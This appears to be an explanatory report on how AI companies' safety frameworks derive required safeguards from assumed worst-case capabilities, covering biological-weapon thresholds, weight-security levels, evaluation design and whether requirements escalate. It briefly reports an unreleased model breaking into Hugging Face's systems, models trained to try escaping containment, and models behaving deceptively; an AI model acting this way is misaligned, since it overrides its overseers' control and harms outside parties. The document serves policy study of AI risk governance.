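# Setting AI safeguards from assumed worst-case capabilities, and whether the requirements escalate

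## What is a safeguard threshold, and where does the worst case come in?

In an AI safety framework, a company that builds the most capable AI models sets out in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and what protections it would then need. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frameworks in late 2023, and more than a dozen companies have followed. Most of the harms covered have never happened, so the writers imagine a harm and work back to the protection that would prevent it. The strength of the protection therefore depends on how bad a case they imagine, and that case can get worse without any new facts about the world. Nuclear planners faced the same problem decades earlier, when they had to choose which accidents a reactor must survive and which attackers a site must stop.

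Biological weapons are the standard example. An earlier version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, set a threshold at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic could not release a model with that ability, or even store it, until the company had put in place protections against misuse by users and against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by attackers other than states. The rule was not a response to any known case of a novice building a weapon with a chatbot's help. The best models of the time probably lacked the ability, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer on rules of this kind.

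### The parts of the rule

A capability threshold is a stated level of model ability at which a developer must add stronger protections, called the required safeguards. A threat model gives the reason for requiring them by describing how an actor could use that ability to cause harm. In the Carnegie Endowment version of the novice case, the actor has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. A model reaches the threshold when its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

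An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model has capability X, safeguard Y will be in place, and that the developer will delay release or further development if Y isn't ready. It appeals partly because people who disagree about the pace of AI can all accept it. Painter (2025) argues in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that anyone who thinks the dangerous capabilities are far off has no reason to object, because if they are right the rule never takes effect. That holds only while the developer acts on evidence that the model has the capability. If the developer instead applies the safeguards whenever it cannot rule the capability out (a practice known as precautionary activation), sceptics may bear the burden of the safeguards despite having been right.

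The real concern is harm, but thresholds are set by ability as a compromise. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, compares the options. The computing power used in training is easy to measure but predicts danger poorly. An explicit limit on risk, like the permitted probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour in aviation, would be the most direct, but nobody has the data to estimate that risk for AI. The brief calls ability an indirect proxy, so somebody has to fill in the rest of the path to harm by assumption.

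### Three places to assume the worst

The first assumption concerns what the model can do. Tests may miss an ability that better prompting or extra tools would bring out, and training a model to refuse dangerous questions conceals some of its knowledge. OpenAI allowed for refusals when it assessed GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model that it offers only to approved organisations. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), the model scored 78.3 per cent on a test of hazardous biological knowledge, just under the 80 per cent that OpenAI treats as a sign of "High" capability. When OpenAI cautiously counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 85.0 per cent, which is above that threshold.

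The assumption is defensible. GPT-6 Astra, which has the same weights but refuses more often, scored only 63.3 per cent on the same test, so models seem to refuse some questions they could answer. But a model couldn't necessarily answer every question it refuses, so 85 per cent is an upper bound rather than a measured score. OpenAI's classification didn't depend on this test alone, since the model passed the mark on three of four evaluations after the adjustment.

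Karnofsky (2024) goes further in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. He considers a model that passes the hardest tests for a dangerous ability that anyone could practically run. The model might still lack that ability in the real world, but no remaining test could settle whether it does, so he suggests that developers should arguably assume a strong possibility that it has the ability.

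The next assumption is about who will misuse the model or steal it, and changing it can change the requirement even if the model stays the same. RAND, an American research institute, grades protection for model weights from SL1 to SL5 by the strength of the attacker to be stopped. Painter, who directs policy at METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, describes SL3 as enough to deter hacking groups without state backing. States are stronger attackers, and people in the field disagree about how long a company could hold one off. SL5 is meant to stop the priority operations of the most capable cyber powers. RAND judges this "currently not possible", as Anthropic (2026) quotes in the announcement of version 3 of its policy. A company that assumes its attacker is a top intelligence service rather than a criminal gang therefore moves from a demanding standard to one it can't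 currently meet.

The little public information about real users doesn't match the threat model's novice very well. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). The company blocked them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. That description leaves the scientists' intentions open, but a planner who considered only novices would have missed them. Anthropic had already extended its own planning to a different group in March 2025, when it added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

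Finally, someone has to assume how much damage would follow. Karnofsky looks for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of costing more than $10 billion. He counts only damage that would remain after people recognize the danger and take countermeasures. This mostly rules out fraud, since banks would invest in detection after the early incidents. The Frontier Model Forum says in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that a path to harm can be credible even if it is unlikely, but it also warns developers against becoming overly speculative.

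Many obstacles stand between a dangerous answer and a dangerous event. Biosecurity experts who test chatbots for AI companies reported getting detailed answers on obtaining genetic material and modifying pathogens, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). But experts also say that an attack would take significant expertise. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, tight enough control of DNA synthesis might stop even a well-advised attacker. A planner who ignores these obstacles is assuming the worst case about harm, perhaps without noticing.

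### How caution multiplies

The three assumptions multiply. The figures below are invented, to show the arithmetic.

| | Central guess | Cautious assumption | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model can really help | 25% | 100% (not ruled out) | 4 |
| Serious attempts | one in 20 years | one in 4 years | 5 |
| Average damage per attempt, if the model helps | $2 billion | $10 billion | 5 |
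| Expected damage per year | $25 million | $2.5 billion | 100 |

None of the cautious guesses looks extreme by itself, but together they raise the expected damage a hundredfold. A safeguard that removed the danger for $500 million a year would be well worth its cost under the cautious guesses, but not under the central ones.

We can also estimate roughly how unlikely such a total is. Suppose a planner sets each of three independent factors at a level that the truth has only a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. All three will exceed their levels together one time in a thousand. The product can also exceed the cautious total in other ways, for example when one factor is far worse than assumed and the others are milder, so the overall chance is higher than that. If the factors are lognormal and equally spread out, it is about 1 in 75, which is still several times stricter than the one-in-ten caution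 the planner wanted. If the factors are not independent, for example because a more helpful model also attracts more attackers, bad values will tend to occur together and the cautious total is more likely to be exceeded.

Companies rarely do this calculation. Estimates of AI risk are mostly qualitative, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, so separate teams can make the cautious choices in separate documents without anyone seeing their combined effect.

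### Tracking, escalation and ratchets

Requirements track the evidence when they rise in step with evidence that models have become more capable or threats more serious, and they escalate when they rise beyond what that evidence supports. A ratchet is a procedure by which people can add requirements but do not withdraw them. Each requirement may have been supported by good evidence when it was added, but it remains in place even if that evidence later weakens.

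An if-then commitment works like a schedule that pairs levels of ability with levels of protection. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in September 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces; by 2026 they could browse the web, run code and take long sequences of actions on their own. More capable models need more protection under the same schedule, so a framework doesn't escalate just because developers must do more as their models improve. Escalation means that, without evidence to justify it, someone has raised the protection required at a given level of ability or lowered the amount of proof needed to place a model at a high level.

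We can tell the two apart by comparing what a developer had to do last year with what it would have to do now for the same model, with the same test results and known attackers. If the demands have grown and nobody can point to a new finding about the model or the people who might abuse it, the requirements have escalated. A discovery that the old tests underrated the model counts as a new finding. There is a ratchet if a reassuring study or a better defence arrives and nobody lowers the requirements.

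OpenAI's handling of Astra looks like tracking because the evidence, though largely the company's own, came before the designation. OpenAI first said that the model might reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, then gathered more evidence and ran further evaluations. After that, in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it concluded that Astra had reached that level and required stronger safeguards.

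A harder case came late in 2026, when Anthropic raised the standards it must meet before training its next generation of models and delayed that training by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that neither an incident nor any credible concern that one had occurred had prompted the decision (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). This alone does not show escalation, because incidents are only one kind of evidence. Anthropic was preparing for a new generation of models, and it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which bears directly on how easily a thief could get in. Escalation would be clearer if an existing model now faced the higher standard too, even though Anthropic had learned nothing new about that model or its likely attackers.

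Forecasts make the distinction even less clear. In November 2026 Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of AI progress. The day before, the company had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based the later determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A requirement based on a forecast can still count as tracking, as long as somebody later checks the forecast and relaxes the requirement if the models fall short.

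### Two opposite worries

One worry is that requirements will rise without limit. The Carnegie Endowment primer concedes that developers will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous ability completely, and planners can always imagine a stronger attacker until they reach the strongest state. Painter adds that the threshold for automated AI research has unusually broad effects. If AI systems can improve themselves, developers can no longer put an upper bound on what else the systems might do, so they have to reconsider every other threat model if they can't rule out that one ability. The burden could be heaviest for small firms. Painter recounts the concern that a frontier startup of 30 people might have to stop its research and put everyone on security.

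The opposite worry is that companies will drop the requirements when they become expensive. Several frameworks include provisions that could allow this. Some let a developer relax its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model without them, on the reasoning that the developer's own model then adds little to the existing risk (its "marginal risk" is small). OpenAI attaches conditions, including that it must keep stronger safeguards than the competitor. Even so, the Frontier Model Forum warns of "risk creep", in which many models each add a little risk but none crosses a threshold alone.

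Critics say that this is already happening. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin accused Anthropic of abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow or stop in version 3 of its policy. Amodei answered his wider criticism of the company by listing sacrifices it had made, including aggressive filtering of biological content and the delay of a model called Mythos; thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these were substantial. They are good evidence that the company will make sacrifices for safety when it chooses to, but weaker evidence that a written requirement would bind it against its wishes. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* makes a broader complaint that someone writing in 2020 might have promised to pause if AI behaved deceptively, yet development continues now that models have done that or nearly done it. Nobody had actually made that promise, however, so the example doesn't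 show a broken commitment.

Escalating requirements can lead a company to abandon them. Anthropic attributed its 2026 revision to a combination of ambiguous test results, a political climate hostile to regulation, and higher-level requirements that a single company could hardly meet. Growing demands on unchanged models would confirm the fear of endless escalation. The fear of abandonment depends more on timing, and the main warning sign is a threshold rewritten just before a model reaches it, when compliance is about to become burdensome. Anthropic says it restructured its policy before reaching the higher levels, which fits that pattern. It also published its reasons and argued that the alternative was to define the higher levels so that compliance would be easy.

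## How do AI safety frameworks get from a feared capability to a required safeguard?

AI companies start with a catastrophe they fear and describe how it could happen. They then decide what a model would have to contribute to it, set a threshold at that contribution, and choose tests for the threshold and the protections it requires.

AI helping novices make biological weapons is the easiest case to follow, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all plan for it. Anthropic documented the steps in the most detail, in version 2.2 of its policy. That version took effect in May 2025 and no longer applies, because the company rewrote the policy in February 2026, but it shows every step from the feared capability to the required safeguard.

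### Following the novice through Anthropic's policy

Anthropic consulted experts and forecasters and commissioned research to decide which dangers to plan for. It included the novice because a model that could coach beginners would greatly increase the number of people able to cause this sort of damage, and because there was no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to compensate. Anthropic set no formal threshold for cyberattacks in this version and promised only to keep studying them, partly because the same skills might help defenders. Whether a requirement existed therefore depended partly on a guess about defences, as well as on the model's capabilities.

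The next step is to work out what the novice lacks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides making a biological weapon into five stages, from the initial idea to release, and OpenAI tests whether a model can supply the sensitive knowledge needed at each one. Anthropic kept its own list of the specific abilities that would worry it. It treated the list as sensitive but planned to share it with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. Limiting access is reasonable because the list might help an attacker, but outsiders can't see whether the list has grown, so they can't use it to check whether Anthropic now demands more of the same model.

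Anthropic's policy words the threshold in two slightly different ways. In the summary table, the model must significantly help people with a basic technical background to create or obtain a weapon *and* deploy it. In the detailed appendix, significant help with obtaining, producing *or* deploying one is enough. Read literally, the appendix sets a much lower threshold, because a model that significantly helped at only one stage would meet it. Anthropic also admitted it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold.

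The appendix assumes an attacker with funding, up to a year to work and no specialised expertise. That is twice as long as the novice in the Carnegie Endowment primer has. The extra time doesn't necessarily make the threshold stricter, because the threshold depends on the difference between what the attacker can do with the model's help and without it, and more time increases both.

Testing came in two rounds. Anthropic first checked whether a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. It counted a model as notably more capable if performance in the risky fields had improved by as much as a fourfold increase in training compute would bring, or if six months of improvements in prompting, fine-tuning and similar techniques had accumulated. A model that met either condition went on to a comprehensive assessment, in which Anthropic had to do four things:

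- show that it had identified the most likely and most damaging routes to harm;
- run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills;
- show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not draw those skills out;
- forecast informally how much the results might improve before the next round.

The testers had to assume that users might bypass the model's safeguards or that someone might steal its weights. They therefore tested versions of the model without safety training, because that training could hide an ability. If Anthropic could not show that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold, it had to act as though the model had reached it.

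Until October 2024, the company specified its evaluations in advance. It dropped that approach, arguing that fixed tests might miss new risks or be too conservative, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It also removed a rule requiring a sixfold safety buffer, because nobody could yet predict reliably how much buffer a model needed. These are good scientific reasons, but a change in what a company finds convincing is harder to spot than a change in a published pass mark.

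A model that reached the novice threshold needed the protections in the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, one set against misuse and another against theft. To prevent misuse, Anthropic had to build several layers of defence and show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get consistent, dangerous help from the model despite them. Anthropic did not set a required number of testing hours or a pass mark, because the right mark would depend on how well it could monitor users and fix weaknesses. It had earlier described four planned layers: controls on who gets access, automated filters that screen requests and answers as they happen, slower checks afterwards, and a procedure for responding to newly discovered ways around the filters.

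A company that publishes its model's weights might never meet such a standard, since anyone who downloads them can probably train the safeguards away. Anthropic conceded that its tests might be impossible to pass when weights are public. Reaching the threshold would therefore come close to a ban on release for a developer of open models.

To guard against theft, Anthropic expected to need roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees in security or related work. In Painter's example of a 30-person startup, that would be two or three people, although a firm that small might need a larger share to do the same job.

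Finally, staff compiled one report on what the model could do and another on whether the safeguards met the standard. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, had to decide both questions. Before going ahead, they had to share their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on its policy. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If it couldn't do that, it had to withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the weights.

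Anthropic also promised to re-approve the safeguards at least once a year. The stated purpose was only to confirm that they were still suitable and sound, not to check whether they were still needed, although an annual review would be a natural time to relax a requirement that had become unnecessary.

### Where the companies draw the line

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) and Meta's February 2025 framework cover the same danger in different terms.

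| Framework and level | What the model can do | What the company must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2, novice threshold | Significantly help people with basic technical training to get, make or use a weapon | Add misuse protections and security against most non-state thieves |
| OpenAI, High | Give novices meaningful help to create a known biological or chemical threat | Add security controls, and misuse safeguards before outside release |
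| OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole production cycle without a human | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google, uplift level 1 | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Reach security level 2+ and judge the remaining risk acceptable before outside release |
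| Meta, High | Help significantly towards a catastrophic scenario without making it achievable | Withhold the model until the risk is lower |
| Meta, Critical | Uniquely enable a whole catastrophic scenario, with no adequate mitigation | Stop development |

Anthropic and OpenAI describe what a person could do with the model's help, whereas Google refers to expected harm, which also depends on how many people would try and how much damage they would do. Google could therefore change its decision about whether a model had reached the level by revising its view of attackers, even if the test results stayed the same.

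When Google decides how strong its protections against misuse must be, it can consider how often people have tried to misuse models of similar ability. Frequent attempts would call for stronger protections, and rare attempts for weaker ones. This makes Google's threshold less predictable, but it means requirements could fall as well as rise, provided the company can detect attempts well enough to trust a low count.

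All three of these companies measure a model's help against a point in the past. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, Anthropic used the online resources of 2023, and Google uses a world without generative AI. This guards against a gradual slide in which each model is only slightly more helpful than the last, so none ever counts as dangerous. But it also means a model stays above the threshold even when equally helpful models become freely available elsewhere. A developer can account for those models only through the separate provisions on marginal risk. The comparison is also hard to carry out, as Anthropic acknowledged.

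The highest capability levels have fewer specified safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High capability as able to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as able to open new ones. The 2025 text lists protections for High but none for Critical in any of its three categories, and it requires OpenAI to halt development at Critical until it has specified them. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, and two weeks later it placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

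A threshold with no safeguard attached can be a sensible placeholder, because nobody knows what will protect against abilities that don't yet exist. But it leaves the company to decide what the threshold requires when it already has a finished or nearly finished model and strong commercial reasons to release it.

### Every ability, or any of them?

In the 2025 text of Meta's framework, a model reaches the Critical level only if it would make an entire scenario achievable. But Meta also withholds a model at the High level, where it helps significantly with important parts of the scenario but doesn't make the whole achievable. The reported claim that Meta asks for no safeguards until a model has every ability a scenario requires therefore roughly fits the Critical level, but not the High level.

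The distinction can greatly change when a requirement takes effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that testers think there is an 80 per cent chance that a model can really help with each of five stages, and that the five are independent. The chance that it can help with at least one stage is then over 99.9 per cent, but the chance that it can help with all five is only 33 per cent. Even if two companies agreed on every test result, the one whose rule required help with any single stage would impose safeguards now, while the one whose rule required help with all five would wait for better models.

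Waiting to require safeguards until a model can help with every stage has some merit, because an attacker has to complete them all. A model that helps with four stages but fails at the fifth may not lead to any additional weapons. But the attacker may get the missing help from a colleague, a textbook or a different model. A better rule would require safeguards when a model removes the obstacles that remain after the attacker has used everything else available. That would put the requirement somewhere between the early extreme and waiting for every stage, probably nearer to the early one, since outside help tends to be easier to find for some stages than for others.

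### Deciding which dangers count

Companies also choose which dangers get a threshold. OpenAI applies five tests, and credits Meta's framework as an influence on them. There must be a plausible route to the harm. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant ability. The outcome must be impossible with existing tools, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

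These tests exclude risks that aren't credible enough, and applying them has shortened the list as well as lengthened it. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework because the risk didn't fit the criteria. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a research list, noting that a builder would need classified knowledge and physical materials that are hard to get, and that nobody can fully study the question outside a classified setting. The same revision made AI self-improvement a full category. The measurability test is the most doubtful of the five, because a danger can be serious even if nobody has found a good way to test for it.

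Version 3.1 of Google's framework added a lower tier for biological and similar weapons, with lighter procedures for capabilities whose likely harm is significant but not severe. Some obligations will therefore begin at a lower level of capability than before.

### Who decides that the protection is enough?

At OpenAI, a panel of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they appoint, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. Google refers only to "the appropriate governance function". In April 2026, Anthropic gave outsiders a little more power by authorising the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request external reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

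OpenAI's 2025 framework gives its advisory group a lot of room for judgement. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the group assesses what is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post, objects that OpenAI specifies no level of assurance and concludes that the document is not much of a commitment. Judging by the text, the criticism is fair, although the framework does list examples of safeguards and ways to measure them.

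Vague wording can also let requirements grow. A company that must reduce risk "sufficiently" can demand twice as much evidence as last year without rewording the requirement. OpenAI has become stricter since one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes new written safety arguments, stronger evidence of good behaviour during training, and a separate safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from internal use to public release. These changes look like tracking, because the company had a concrete reason for them. But a reader who compared only the wording of the thresholds would miss them.

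### Choosing the thief

The SL1 to SL5 scale for protecting weights comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues. They sort attackers into five classes by the size of their operation and match a security level to each. A company reaches a level if it can probably stop an attack by the corresponding class of attacker.

| Security level | Attacker to be stopped | Rough size of the operation | Budget |
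|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person for several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One person for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people for several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading cyber powers, in standard operations | 100 people for a year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The strongest cyber powers, in priority operations | 1,000 people for years | Up to $1 billion |

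The budget grows a millionfold from the bottom of the table to the top, so moving up a single level is a large change. RAND gives sample measures for each level but warns that they are not a complete standard. Google adopts RAND's goals but not the measures.

The company documents roughly describe what each step adds. Anthropic's baseline standard, whose aim is roughly that of SL2, consists of ordinary good practice: supplier checks, visitor logs, security keys, separated networks and prompt software updates. For SL3, Google mentions measures that prevent any one person from accessing the weights on their own and make it harder to move data out. For SL4, it would isolate the weights further and strengthen the data centres. There is no comparable set of measures for SL5, which RAND considers out of reach for now and expects companies to need the national security community's help to reach.

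Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with newly invented attacks, and about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. Anthropic argued that further testing should confirm that a model at this level wouldn't make the excluded attackers meaningfully more dangerous.

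ASL-3 also excludes "sophisticated" insiders, but the label is misleading. Anthropic applies it to anyone who has standing access to systems that handle the weights, or can request temporary access, regardless of skill. In May 2025 Anthropic widened this exclusion, which had previously covered only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Since RAND's third class includes insiders, ASL-3 arguably falls somewhat short of SL3 on this point.

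The reasoning behind these exclusions is that the people who would gain most from the model are not the people best able to steal it. Google makes the same argument about biological weapons, saying that the actors with few resources who would benefit are unlikely to mount a theft on the scale of RAND's third class. But someone who steals the weights may sell them or post them online, and then novices could get a copy with no safeguards. The argument works fairly well for state intelligence services, which have little reason to share weights they want to keep to themselves, but less well for an angry or indebted employee, who might leak or sell them.

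Google also weighs the benefits of security against its drawbacks. It accepts that a state might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, yet recommends only level 2+, its own step between SL2 and SL3, because automated defence could reduce the harm and stronger security would slow innovation. For a model that has substantially accelerated AI research, it recommends SL3. For one that could replace any of its teams working on AI capabilities at similar cost, it recommends SL4 despite the expense, and stresses that the whole field would have to adopt it. The same state might well be the thief in all these cases, but the recommended level changes with how much damage Google expects and which drawbacks it will accept to prevent it.

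Planners also have to decide what kind of attacker the misuse filters should withstand. Until recently, Anthropic tested its filters partly by paying outsiders to break them. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company says it may in future face people more sophisticated than those methods can imitate, and that it wants to stay ahead even of state-sponsored teams. It therefore set out to build an internal system that could find weaknesses in its chemical and biological filters at least as well as its hundreds of paid outsiders combined, and reported success in October 2026, almost three months early. The assumed attacker here is much stronger than a novice with a science degree. Anthropic prepared for it based on a forecast, but the project was a voluntary goal, not a condition for releasing a model.

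RAND's table doesn't include the newest attacker, the model itself. Google uses RAND's levels for this case too, while admitting that RAND didn't design them for it. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the containment. A planner defending against human attackers can stop at the most capable nation-state, but there is no such natural ceiling for an attacker that improves with every generation of models.

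### The European rule

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, regulates both halves of this process. Signatories must state which attackers their security against theft is meant to stop, and these must include outsiders without state backing as well as insiders. In April 2026, Google raised its recommendation for biological, cyber and manipulation risks to level 2+ to cover exactly those two groups. The match suggests that the Code played a part, although Google's record of changes doesn't mention the Code.

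Signatories must divide each major risk into measurable tiers defined by what a model can do, though they may add other measures, such as an estimate of the risk. At least one tier must lie beyond what the signatory's model has already reached. If tiers don't suit a particular risk, signatories may use a different kind of criterion.

Requiring a tier that no model has yet reached stops a company from running out of thresholds just as its models become most dangerous. Whenever a model reaches the highest tier, the company must imagine a worse ability and add another tier. Adding a tier isn't escalation in itself, because the protections required at lower tiers stay the same. But each new tier describes an ability that nobody has yet observed, so where it is set depends heavily on what the writers assume.

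Anthropic had similarly promised to define the tests for the next level by the time it built models at the current one. It dropped that promise in March 2025 because dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices fit the Code and a Californian law. It is based on the Preparedness Framework, which has only two levels, and Astra has reached the higher one for cybersecurity. If OpenAI relies on those levels to satisfy the Code, it now needs a third.

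## What happens when tests cannot rule a dangerous capability out?

Tests for dangerous abilities often give no clear answer. A model may pass some and fail others, or pass them all when the tests are much easier than the real task. The developer then needs a rule about the burden of proof. It could add safeguards only after someone shows that the model has the ability, or add them unless the developer can show that the model lacks it.

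In the cases that matter most, the leading companies have followed the stricter rule, which Anthropic had written into its policy. With a weak model, a developer could meet this burden by pointing to tasks the model failed. Painter calls this an inability argument, and warned in early 2025 that it was getting harder to make for almost every threat. His colleagues at METR had spent months devising AI research tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, and models already did about as well on them as people did in two hours. Once models pass the hardest tasks testers can practically write, the developer can no longer make the inability argument, whether or not the models have the dangerous capability.

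Painter also distinguishes between exploring what a model can do and putting an upper bound on it. To find an upper bound, testers have to make the tasks harder until the model starts failing. A company that only tries some tasks and reports the scores has not shown that the model lacks an ability, although its public statements can easily give that impression.

### Testing the worst version of a model

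Like Anthropic, OpenAI tests versions of its models that don't refuse requests, which it calls "helpful-only" models. It did this for ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, and also tried different prompts and supporting tools. It still described the results as a lower bound on what the model could do.

Models with public weights need a harsher test, because an attacker can add abilities as well as remove refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss, its open-weight model, before releasing it. The researchers assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this adversary, they trained the model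 to stop refusing requests, then trained it further in biology and hacking with OpenAI's own best methods.

The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. It still scored below o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, where it led by a single point. On outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the two did about equally well. The hacking version barely improved. The original model had never refused hacking tasks. It mostly failed them because it managed its time poorly and used tools clumsily, and extra hacking practice did little to fix this. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High level in both fields. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the specially trained versions had not reached High either, and OpenAI released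 the weights.

This is much better evidence than a count of refusals, but the bound is only as reliable as the testers' imitation of an attacker. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools were basic. Someone may find a stronger method later, and OpenAI cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. The risk also depends on which attacker is assumed. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking challenge to solve three quarters of them. Someone searching open-source code offline could make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live network would probably be detected.

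The team also compared gpt-oss with rival open models and found that it added little to what was already available. The true difference was probably even smaller, because the team hadn't given the rivals the same extra training. They still advised developers to consider total risk as well as added risk, because of the same "risk creep" that worries the Frontier Model Forum.

### What a passed test is worth

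A hypothetical example shows how much the quality of the test matters. Suppose that a new model has a 10 per cent chance of having a dangerous capability, and that 95 per cent of capable models pass the test for it. If the test is easy, 60 per cent of incapable models also pass, compared with only 10 per cent if it is sharp. Under its own rule, the developer must apply safeguards unless the chance that the model has the capability is below 5 per cent.

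| | Easy test | Sharp test |
|---|---|---|
| Capable models that pass | 95% | 95% |
| Incapable models that pass | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of the capability after a pass | 15% | 51% |
| Chance of the capability after a fail | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Harmless models flagged, out of 900 | 540 | 90 |
| Capable models missed, out of 100 | 5 | 5 |

The figures are for 1,000 imagined models, 100 of them capable. On the easy test, 95 capable and 540 incapable models pass, so a model that passes has a 95 in 635 chance (about 15 per cent) of being capable. On the sharp test the chance is 95 in 185, or about 51 per cent.

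Passing either test triggers the safeguards, although passing one leaves the capability unlikely and passing the other makes it slightly more likely than not. The 10 per cent chance was already high enough to require safeguards before any testing, so under this rule a test can only excuse a model from them. Both tests miss the same five capable models, so the sharp test provides no extra safety, but it spares 450 more harmless models from safeguards.

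An easy test also becomes less informative as models improve in general. Eventually nearly every model passes, whether or not it has the dangerous capability, so a pass leaves the chance that it does at about 10 per cent, the same as before the test. The developer must then put safeguards on every new model, even though it has no evidence that any of them is more dangerous than the last. Requirements can spread this way without anyone changing a threshold. The natural remedy is to use tests that better distinguish models with the capability from those without it.

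### Precaution in biology

Anthropic was the first to activate a higher level of safeguards as a precaution. It had concluded that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need ASL-3 protections, but according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it began preparing them for later models. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, while saying it had not yet determined whether the model required those protections. It ruled out a need for stronger protections for Opus 4, and it released Claude Sonnet 4 under the lower ASL-2 standard.

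Besides caution, Anthropic said it started early so that it could test and refine the protections before it needed them. The new filters used some extra computing power and occasionally blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic also said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. In February 2026, however, it reported that it had been improving the protections since introducing them, and that the evidence on biological risk was still ambiguous.

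OpenAI followed in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology. It had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe harm, which was its threshold for High. But it argued that its previous models had already been very close to that threshold, and that several small improvements could together be enough for a model to reach it. Boaz Barak, a researcher at the company, said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the system without comprehensive protections, Fortune (2025) reported. The next month, OpenAI applied the same argument to the main reasoning model in its GPT-5 family.

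ChatGPT agent's test results were mixed. It scored below the median expert at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought it could greatly help graduate students and others with laboratory experience. They thought beginners would still lack practical skills and judgement, and noted that the system's mistakes could delay even a semi-experienced person by months. They worried most about a novice with resources who kept trying.

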